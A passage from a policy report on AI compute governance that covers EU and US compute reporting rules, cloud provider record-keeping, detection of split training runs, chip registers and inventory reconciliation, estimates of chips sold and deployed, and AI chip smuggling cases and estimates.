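A verifier would also need to know the number format to convert even an exact total into chip-hours, because the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its format. A single total also doesn't show how the developer divided the computing between stages of training. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 substantially outperformed GPT-4o on science and mathematics tests after a small amount of reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks the same computing would have made almost no difference if OpenAI had used it for more pretraining. A gap of a few per cent in a developer's account could therefore leave out training that substantially improved the model.

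A separate rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. According to *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, the baseline criterion is that the modifier takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The criterion applies to each company's contribution separately, so if three companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, none of them meets it, even though together they have added 90%. Other thresholds exist, and the Commission may change its approach.

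### What regulators can ask to see

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign as one way to show that they comply with the Act, provides for a more detailed record. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the code, has entries for training compute, how it was measured, the energy used in training, and how long training took. The form has entries for that time in both calendar days and "hardware days" (the number of days multiplied by the number of chips of each type).

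Companies complete the form but do not routinely send it in. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has to request each item and state why it needs it. The code's *Transparency Chapter* then requires signatories to supply the latest version within a set period. National authorities, whose requests go through the AI Office, receive training compute only to the nearest order of magnitude and training time only as a range, such as one to three months. Businesses that build products on the model receive neither figure.

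With both hardware days and FLOP, the AI Office could check that the two are consistent. The form's sample entries illustrate this, though they do not describe one real model. One lists 400,000 days on NVIDIA's A100 and 200,000 on the H100, enough for 2.75 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the peak rates the Commission uses elsewhere. Another gives training compute of 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If a company submitted both for the same model, they would imply 87% utilization, far above what large training runs achieve in 16-bit numbers. An official would have good reason to ask which entry was wrong or which number format the company had used.

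The check would be coarse, however, because the form accepts hardware days to a single significant figure. An entry of 2 × 10<sup>5</sup> could mean anything from 150,000 to 250,000. The check would also test only whether the company's figures are consistent. A company that understated its hardware days and its FLOP by the same proportion would pass.

The form covers inference in much less detail. The company chooses a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens on 64 A100s, and reports how many operations it takes. The form has no entry for how much output the service produces, so the reported figure would stay the same even if the service grew tenfold in a year. Any account based on the form would therefore be missing the total amount of computing used for inference.

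### American thresholds and a reporting duty that lapsed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents. The release report does not have to state how much computing was used. A developer near the threshold has to estimate its compute to know whether the law applies, but it can keep the estimate private. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on safety plans and incident reports,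 and amendments brought it close to California's law.

The federal government briefly went further. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report on any model training that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also required anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This second requirement, unlike the European notice, would have started a register of chips. It applied to clusters that were in a single data centre and had a peak rate of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The 100,000 H100s in the example peak at 9.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second in 16-bit numbers, just under the threshold, and at about twice that in 8-bit numbers, so whether their owner had to report them could have depended on the format it used for the calculation.

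The Commerce Department proposed two rules to implement the order. The first, from January 2024, would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues saw this as the start of a record-keeping role for cloud companies and wanted to extend it to domestic customers working at the largest scale. The second rule, from September 2024, would have required companies to report every quarter on training and clusters, including plans for the next six months. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before either rule became final.

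Developers could report regularly but less often than the Commerce Department wanted. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed national registers in which developers would enter a model before deployment, with its training and post-training compute and general information about the hardware. They would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. This would keep a model's compute total reasonably current, but it would be far too infrequent to show changes in a service that runs continuously.

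### Cloud companies as record keepers

The companies that rent out chips could supply details that developers leave out. Heim and colleagues compare them to airlines and banks, which check their customers' identities and keep records on them. In their account, a cloud company would keep selected, high-level information about its customers' use of computing, but would report it to the authorities only where the law required it. Even without regular reports, the records would be useful because investigators could consult them after an incident.

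Heim and colleagues also propose that cloud companies verify some of what customers claim and restrict those that break the rules, but both tasks depend on the records. The definition of a cloud company covers businesses that rent out hardware for customers to use as they like, but not services that sell access to a finished model. The records would therefore show that an AI company had rented chips, and might show that it used them for inference, but not who had used the resulting service. Heim and colleagues also warn that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopted the scheme.

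### When complete records do not add up

Suppose a law requires reports on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a developer wants to hide a run of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It splits the run equally among three cloud companies, moving the partly trained weights from one to the next. All three keep perfect records, but each records only 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is below the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank transfer to keep each part below the reporting limit. A developer could also train copies of the model at several providers at once and combine their updates over the internet, or disguise the training as something else.

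Seferis and Fist think that providers could detect all of these if they pooled their records. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, that each knows who its customers are, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using identifiers instead of names. They admit that only some of this reporting exists and that the main obstacle is political, because countries would have to agree on a procedure.

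Each provider would first compare a job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potentially training. The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, because several smaller jobs can together exceed that threshold. For a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. A second procedure takes all of one customer's flagged jobs and adds together those that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined number or rate of operations is too high, someone inspects the customer.

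Seferis and Fist would deliberately set the limit on the rate so low that anyone staying under it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. Performing 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in three years takes about 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, the peak rate of roughly 1,070 H100s. The limit on total operations would also catch smaller customers if they run long enough. At peak rate, a chat service on 100 H100s passes 10<sup>24</sup> operations after about four months. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms on the grounds that few companies can afford frontier training, but many more can afford 100 chips. The scheme would need some way to keep long-running services from filling the list, such as counting operations over a fixed period. A longer period would catch slower training but cause more false alarms.

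*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that the defence fails if tenants can disguise training as other work. This is only partly true of the limits, because a disguised job still has to include the operations and traffic that the training needs, whatever the disguise adds. The objection is stronger at the inspection stage, when someone has to decide which of the flagged services is training.

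Identifying customers may be the weaker point, because the second procedure adds up jobs under one customer identifier. A developer that acts through five companies will have five separate totals unless somebody connects them. Egan and Heim (2023) propose in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that each provider be responsible for noticing when one organisation poses as several customers. They also suggest that providers share information to find customers who buy from more than one of them.

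Training on many small clusters at once is harder to detect than training in stages, and it is becoming more practical. The clusters normally have to exchange updates comparable in size to the model after each training step, but newer methods exchange far less. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut this traffic about 500-fold, though with only four servers of eight H100s each and models of up to a billion parameters. They expect frontier training to remain visible even with a 1,000-fold reduction, because the remaining traffic would be large and regular. Their detection method fails if the clusters can work almost independently, for example by training parts of a model separately and joining them at the end.

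*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is less confident. It describes this form of structuring as significantly more feasible than before and says developers could probably mask the communication, but it leaves open how likely anyone is to try. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says developers might scatter their own hardware specifically to avoid registration. The lapsed American order would have been vulnerable to this. Ten data centres with 20,000 H100s each would together have had twice the capacity that required reporting, measured at 16-bit precision, but each would have had only a fifth of the threshold.

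### What developers publish and outsiders estimate

Most of what the public knows about the computing behind AI models comes from voluntary disclosure. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, May 2026) reports that, for more than 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, the documentation gave no recoverable sign of which chips had trained them. Disclosure is rarer for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for 38% of its closed models, and the share disclosed by developers is lower because some entries come from other sources.

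A "sign" in this survey also gives much less information than an entry in a job record. The software that Ríos and colleagues used searched each model's description, research paper and code for clues about who made the chips. It treated a reference to CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, as strong evidence, although code can mention CUDA because the finished model runs on NVIDIA chips. Even a correct match doesn't show how many chips were used or how long they ran. For Chinese developers, some of the information appears only in Chinese-language announcements. Press reports say DeepSeek used Huawei chips for training, but its model documentation does not disclose this.

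Outsiders fill such gaps with the same two formulas that companies use for their notices. The European Commission did so for eight models when it set the threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. One was an image model whose developer had reported 200,000 hours on A100s. The Commission assumed 50% utilization and got about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At 20%, the average utilization that Pedersen and colleagues measured for training on NVIDIA's own clusters, the result would be 4.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than half the threshold. For a language model trained for 370,000 hours on H100s, the same two assumptions give 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, both above the threshold.

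Uncertainty about utilization alone therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5, even when the developer has published the chip type and hours. The formula based on the model's design avoids this problem. It gives 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens of training data, but outsiders can use it only if the developer has published the parameter and token counts. For the largest companies, outsiders lack even the chip type that the hardware formula requires. Ríos and colleagues report that public sources connect both OpenAI and Anthropic with chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, but neither company discloses which hardware trained which model.

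## Counting accelerators: sales records, machine discovery and site inspection

Compiling a register of chips is easier than finding out which chips trained which model. A company can compile one for its own cluster using purchase records, software scans and a walk through the building. Outsiders have to work from sales figures, building permits and satellite images.

### The purchase ledger

A chip usually appears in several companies' books before anyone switches it on. NVIDIA often sells chips to server manufacturers, which build them into servers and sell the servers to a cloud company or an AI developer. The final buyer may record a server as a single item, without the serial numbers of the accelerators inside. To trace one chip, a verifier then has to use three companies' records to link the chip's serial number to a server and the server to an owner.

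A ledger includes chips in storage and in transit, as long as someone has paid for them. It becomes less accurate once the chips are in use. When an accelerator fails under warranty, the maker sends a replacement with a different serial number, and because there is no purchase, the buyer's accountants may never hear of it. Resale can also leave chips missing from both companies' ledgers, if the seller deletes a server and the buyer forgets to add it, or counted twice, if the buyer adds it and the seller forgets to delete it.

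### Device identities, scans and floor counts

A cryptographic device identity is harder to fake than a serial number, which anyone can copy onto another label. The maker stores a secret key inside each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. To check a chip's identity, a verifier sends it a random number, the chip signs the number, and the verifier checks the signature against the certificate. A correct reply proves that something holding the key answered just now. It does not prove where the chip is, and it provides no evidence about chips that nobody contacted. Scher and Thiergart see the secret key as the main security problem if chips are to report their own location, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

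Discovery software lists the hardware connected to a server. The server's operating system detects each device attached to the processor, and the device returns a code for its maker and model. A small program then reads the serial numbers and sends them to a central database. For NVIDIA GPUs, it can use NVML, the company's software library for reading a GPU's built-in counters. These scans can find chips missing from the ledger, but they miss servers that are switched off, are on a separate network, or lack the program. A tenant who rents a whole server often controls its operating system, so the owner may not be able to scan it. Scans can also count too many chips, because software can split one accelerator among several virtual machines that each report a device. Matching the physical serial numbers should remove these duplicates.

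Most data-centre servers offer a second route through their management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that staff use to control the server remotely. It keeps running when the server is off, provided the server still has power, and on many models it can list the installed accelerators without using the tenant's operating system. Neither route can count accelerators in a server that is still in its crate. The operator also runs both systems and could edit the lists before handing them over.

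A floor count does not depend on the operator's software. Inspectors go through every room, including the storerooms, count the servers, and open some of them to count the accelerators and read their serial numbers. If they instead multiply the number of servers by eight, they will miss empty sockets. They should also check that chips listed in the ledger are on the floor, which tests its correctness, and that chips on the floor are listed in the ledger, which tests its completeness.

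Sampling the ledger means the first of these checks takes fairly little work. If 2% of the chips in a large ledger are not where they should be, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the sample can't include chips that nobody entered in the ledger. Inspectors can find some of those by sampling chips on the floor, but only in buildings they know about.

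### Reconciling three records of one hall

Suppose a cloud company declares a hall of H100 servers with eight accelerators each. Its purchase ledger lists 1,040 accelerators, a discovery scan finds 984, and inspectors count 1,032. The ledger and the inspectors' count differ by only eight chips, but their serial numbers differ much more. A verifier who looked at the totals alone might put the gap down to a miscount.

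| Where the chips are | Ledger | Scan | Floor count |
|---|---|---|---|
| In working servers | 984 | 984 | 984 |
| In three servers switched off for repair | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Original spares in the storeroom | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Warranty replacements in the storeroom | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| In a server that a customer owns | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| In two servers that the company says it sold | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty chips returned to the maker | 10 | 0 | 0 |
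| Total | 1,040 | 984 | 1,032 |

The ledger lists 26 chips that are no longer on site and omits 18 that are there. These errors almost cancel out, so the totals look close. The scan found nothing that was missing from the other two records, but it confirmed that 984 chips were working.

The verifier needs different evidence for each row. Engineers can restart the three servers and repeat the scan. The maker can confirm that it received ten faulty chips and sent ten replacements. The customer's server can supply 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it belongs in an account of the hall, though not in the company's ledger.

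The 16 sold chips matter most. If the sale was genuine, the buyer will have the same serial numbers in its records and on its premises. If the company only moved the two servers to another building, it still has 11,520 chip-hours a month that inspecting this hall would not reveal. The corrected register would have 1,058 entries. It would include the 26 chips that have left, because one of their serial numbers may turn up elsewhere.

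### Estimating chips from sales

Outsiders cannot match serial numbers for the whole world. The most detailed public substitute is a group of databases from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of chip sales explains how the researchers work back from money to chips. For NVIDIA, they take each quarter's revenue from AI computing hardware, divide it among chip models using what the company tells investors, and then divide by price:

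chips sold = hardware revenue × share from that model ÷ average price

The estimate for Google's TPUs starts with the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and uses a price estimated from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. The estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips relies mainly on a company statement, and the estimate for Huawei's chips relies mainly on other analysts.

The model can be checked against figures from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped, excluding China, 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and what amounts to 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which are 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. As in the hall, the total was more accurate than its parts, with an error of only about 2%.

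Chips from other makers are harder to count. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. Published figures for Huawei's 2025 production range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

Inventory also complicates the count. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, produced about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI treats the difference as small chips for devices outside data centres. But Cambricon's production figure appears to cover all its products, so some of the 14,000 extra units sold may have been made in earlier years.

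Even the word "GPU" needs a definition. Huang actually spoke of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, because he counted both pieces of silicon in each package. The most common Blackwell rack holds 36 "superchips", which are 72 GPUs by the usual count and 144 by Huang's. If a register let each company choose what to count, its figures could be wrong by a factor of four even if every company reported honestly.

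Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chip models by converting them to H100 equivalents, or H100e. It divides each chip's peak rate for 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100e and Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. H100e is a reasonable unit for the upper limit on computing, although real performance differs from the specification. But a million H100e could be a million H100s, 435,000 TPUv7s or 1.5 million Trainium2s, so an inspector can't use the total to work out how many devices should be in a room.

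By the end of 2025, the makers in the database had sold about 20 million H100e, more than half of it that year. Epoch AI thinks the makers it leaves out probably account for less than 10% of the world's stock. For most individual estimates, the 90% confidence interval spans roughly a factor of two. The total includes chips that owners have since retired but excludes unsold chips. NVIDIA alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, equal to about 30% of a quarter's sales.

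### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of chip owners divides these sales among companies, using the companies' financial reports and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

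Roughly a quarter of NVIDIA's computing power has no full breakdown by owner. It belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and other businesses. The share is probably smaller for all chipmakers together, since subtracting the holdings of the five largest owners, the Chinese companies, the AI developer xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave from the 20 million H100e leaves about a sixth. This remainder is a rough figure because it combines several rounded estimates, and it would include any smuggled chips.

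CoreWeave's chips are difficult to count, even though it publishes more than most companies. It reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts (MW) of capacity at the end of 2024, but only megawatts for 2025. Epoch AI estimates from the added power that about 497,000 GPUs were running at the end of 2025. Its estimate rises to 520,000 when it includes chips waiting for installation, which implies that 23,000 were waiting. But the same document gives the number waiting as 79,000. That is about what CoreWeave would have needed for the whole of the next quarter, and Epoch AI assumes that only 40% of those chips had arrived by the end of the year, so the document appears to contain an error.

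Epoch AI's *FAQ* assigns chips that an AI company rents to the cloud company that owns them. A separate database, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates the chips five developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned them.

| Developer | H100e used (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
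| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Adding these figures to the owners' totals would count most of the chips twice. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, products and, in Google's case, cloud customers. A purchase ledger would not show this division, since the chips have the same owner however they are used.

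A data centre's tenant can change while its owner stays the same, and a register of owners would not record the change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents. There can also be intermediaries, such as Microsoft, which rents chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them out to its own customers.

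### Estimating chips from buildings

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database starts from buildings instead of sales. The researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. In one case they knew only that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

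AI data centres usually have large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. Permits for the generators often state how many there are and how much power each supplies. From the type, number and size of the cooling units, the researchers estimate how much heat a site can remove, and from that the power available to the computing equipment. Then they estimate the chips:

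number of chips = power for computing equipment ÷ power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

CoreWeave's figures imply 1,472 watts per H100, so 100 MW would support about 68,000 of them. The same power would support 48,000 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, at about 2,080 watts each, but they would provide around 1.8 times as much computing. The researchers often have to infer the chip model from what the owner was buying at the time. Because chip models differ, a site with more power can have less computing, as is the case with two of the largest sites. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has 1,037 MW and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has 946 MW, but Epoch AI credits New Carlisle with about a quarter less computing.

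Where the researchers could compare the cooling model with another estimate of a site's power, the model's results were 77% to 118% of that estimate. But they had adjusted the model to fit these cases, so it may be less accurate for new sites. Epoch AI expects a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. At that accuracy, a site estimated at 100 MW could have a true capacity of 71 to 140 MW, enough for about 49,000 to 95,000 H100s. Hundreds of undeclared servers would fit within that range. Power capacity also shows only how many chips a building could support, not how many it contains.

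Undeclared sites are harder still. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Small sites are also easier to miss. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 7 MW, and Epoch AI says it may overlook many sites below 100 MW. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, images serve as an independent check on permits and company statements, which is more realistic than expecting images to reveal every secret cluster.

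Scher and Thiergart would monitor data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable. Only a few companies make the chips, so a verifier has fewer places to watch, and distributed training makes any single data centre less important.

### Why sales and sites do not match

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, out of roughly 15 million that makers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the database had grown to 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for November 2026 is 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%.

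Part of the gap between sales records and site counts comes from the delay between a chip's sale and its first use. A maker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server manufacturer, and the chips can take weeks or months more to start work. Epoch AI estimates that, of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter and about 12 million if it is two. Between a fifth and two-fifths of the computing power sold by then would therefore have been in storage, in transit or in unfinished data centres.

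The 45% is a share of deployed capacity, so delay should not account for the missing 55%. The rest has to be in places the database leaves out. It mostly excludes data centres that opened before 2024, prioritises large sites, and covers the United States better than other countries. Some of the missing capacity may no longer exist, since the sales figures still include retired chips.

The two counts share data, so neither is an independent check on the other. Epoch AI uses its sales total to calculate what share of the world's AI computing its sites cover, and its database of owners to guess which chips are in a building. The database of owners takes its data on xAI's chips from the list of sites. If the sales total were too low, the coverage would look too high, and the site data would not reveal the mistake.

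Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) uses different counting rules. It adds up NVIDIA GPUs cluster by cluster, as of 1 July 2026, and separates those deployed from those being installed or only announced. It assigns each cluster to its owner or operator and does not count the same chips again under a tenant. It does not estimate chip numbers for cloud companies that do not disclose them.

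These rules prevent most double counting but leave out most of the chips. The index lists 460,904 deployed Hopper GPUs, about 12% of the 4 million that NVIDIA had shipped outside China by the previous October. It lists 100,128 GPUs in combined Grace-Blackwell systems as deployed worldwide, 308,640 as being installed and 1.66 million as announced.

The gap is especially clear at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI. Epoch AI put its capacity at about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or some 200,000 Blackwell GPUs, which is twice what the index counts as deployed worldwide. The index lists Abilene among its largest announced and installing projects, with a target of 450,000, so the difference may lie in when a chip counts as deployed rather than in what is being built there. The index is best used as a minimum. Air Street Press also notes that its figures for large private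 clusters are estimates, while those for national supercomputers are exact where published.

### Enrolling chips in a register

New chips are easier to register than existing ones. The maker would give each chip an identity and enter it in the register before shipping. The seller and buyer would both confirm every sale, so neither could record a false one alone. A rental would add a temporary entry for the tenant, and scrapped or stolen chips would stay in the register, marked as such. To encourage honest entries, the maker could pay a refundable deposit on each chip, which later owners would receive in instalments as long as the chip's entry was up to date.

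For chips already in use, Scher and Thiergart propose that owners report what they have and inspectors visit the data centres to count it. The inspectors would install security cameras to make sure declared chips do not leave. This could begin immediately because it needs no new hardware, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. Chips that can prove their own location would reduce the number of visits needed, but most would have to be new or be fitted with an extra processor.

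Enrolment could start with the makers' lists of serial numbers. Each buyer would either claim a chip or name the company it sold it to, and inspectors would check samples in both directions. Since five companies own 71% of the computing power, their records would quickly cover most of it. The rest would take longer because it is spread across dozens of cloud companies and an unknown number of resellers. Older chips without a cryptographic identity would need tamper-evident labels or more frequent visits.

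A register also needs a minimum purchase size, or it would have to include every researcher who buys a single card. But any minimum gives large buyers a reason to split their orders, much as a developer can split a training run among cloud companies. Publishing the register would let outsiders spot mistakes, but it would also reveal where companies and governments keep their chips.

At the end of enrolment, some serial numbers on the makers' lists would have no registered owner. Many of those chips would have been scrapped, broken or lost through careless bookkeeping. Any chips that someone had deliberately hidden would also be unclaimed, and no one could distinguish them from the rest using the register alone.

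## Chips missing from the record: smuggling cases and location checks

Smuggling is one reason a chip on a maker's list may have no owner or the wrong owner in a register. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Anyone who ships them there without a licence has to keep them out of the records or record a false destination. Court documents describe how some smugglers allegedly did this.

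### How smuggled chips appeared in the paperwork

In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people living in the United States with exporting NVIDIA chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the alleged conspiracy ran from September 2023 to November 2025 and involved four shipments. The first two took 400 A100s to China. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which contained 50 separate H200s and ten supercomputers with H100s. The buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never dealt in real estate despite its name.

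A much larger case followed in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. False documents named this company as the end user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They also allege that the defendants deceived the manufacturer's auditors and a government inspector about servers that had already left.

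The manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, is not a defendant. One of the three defendants, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a co-founder of the company pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial that November, and that the third defendant was still a fugitive.

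In a third case, a Texas man pleaded guilty to smuggling chips. He funded the purchases with more than $50 million from companies and individuals with ties to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

| Case | Period | Quantity | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | September 2023 to November 2025 | 400 A100s exported, two further shipments stopped | Contracts and destination |
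| Texas, December 2025 | October 2024 to May 2025 | $160 million of H100s and H200s, some of them seized | Contents of the shipments |
| New York, March 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted | End user |

The original purchases were real in all three cases, so a maker's list of serial numbers could have included every one of these chips. But the smugglers falsified where the chips were going, who would use them, or what was in the box, so such a list would be complete but incorrect. Having both the seller and the buyer confirm each sale would not have helped in the New York case either, because two of the three defendants worked for the manufacturer and executives at the buyer allegedly helped prepare the false documents.

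The Justice Department did not explain in its Florida or New York announcement how investigators first learned of either scheme. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions that in the New York case, the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public. Officials therefore suspected the buyer well before outsiders could have corrected their records.

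Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but NVIDIA catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or there may be an innocent explanation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang says his company has "counted every one" of the GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

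### Where the figure of 140,000 comes from

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published their working paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total, producing a distribution of totals.

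The simulation has two smuggling routes. On the first, many small sellers obtain chips through shell companies:

chips per year = number of sellers × chips per seller per month × 12

Grunewald and Fist assume 38 to 150 sellers, based on about 70 that journalists had found advertising online, and 17 to 1,000 chips per seller per month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 130 chips per seller per month, give roughly 118,000 chips a year.

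On the second route, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips each and send 40% to 99% of them to China. The model gives a 75% chance that only the first route was used on a large scale and a 20% chance that both were. The remaining 5% is the chance that the whole framework is wrong.

Sales per seller affect the estimate most, because the top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom. The news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of only about 200 chips per seller per year. With 70 sellers, the total would be 14,000 chips, a tenth of the published median. They assumed more because some reports described single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. This is reasonable, but it means a few large transactions account for much of the estimate. Grunewald and Fist also warn that the model probably understates how difficult smuggling is,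 because they looked for ways smuggling could succeed.

Epoch AI published a newer estimate in April 2026, covering all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips, which is within the CNAS range. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that American rules generally permitted when Epoch AI made the estimate.

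Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. Its researchers added up alleged diversions outside China and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e. They also multiplied the number of sellers inside China by their sales, largely following the CNAS method, and got 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the second figure is not independent of the CNAS estimate. Neither is an estimate of 452,000 by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, who started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

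### Why prosecutions do not give a rate

Estimating total smuggling from known cases requires knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions comes to about 282,000 H100e. The true total would be about 350,000 if the list covered 80% of it and 2.8 million if the list covered 10%, before adjusting for false allegations or chips that never reached China. Epoch AI chose a median detection rate of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range for this rate as 10–80% in the text but 10–60% in a footnote.

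The list also depends heavily on two cases, the New York case and Megaspeed, which together make up almost 90% of it. The same list compiled before either became public would have totaled only about 30,000 H100e. In the New York case, the amount diverted could be anything from the $510 million that prosecutors specify to nearly the full $2.5 billion.

The number of prosecutions can rise because smuggling increases or because investigators look harder. Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Doubling that number would probably produce more cases even if smugglers moved fewer chips. Cases also include failed attempts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three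 people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company for shipment through Thailand.

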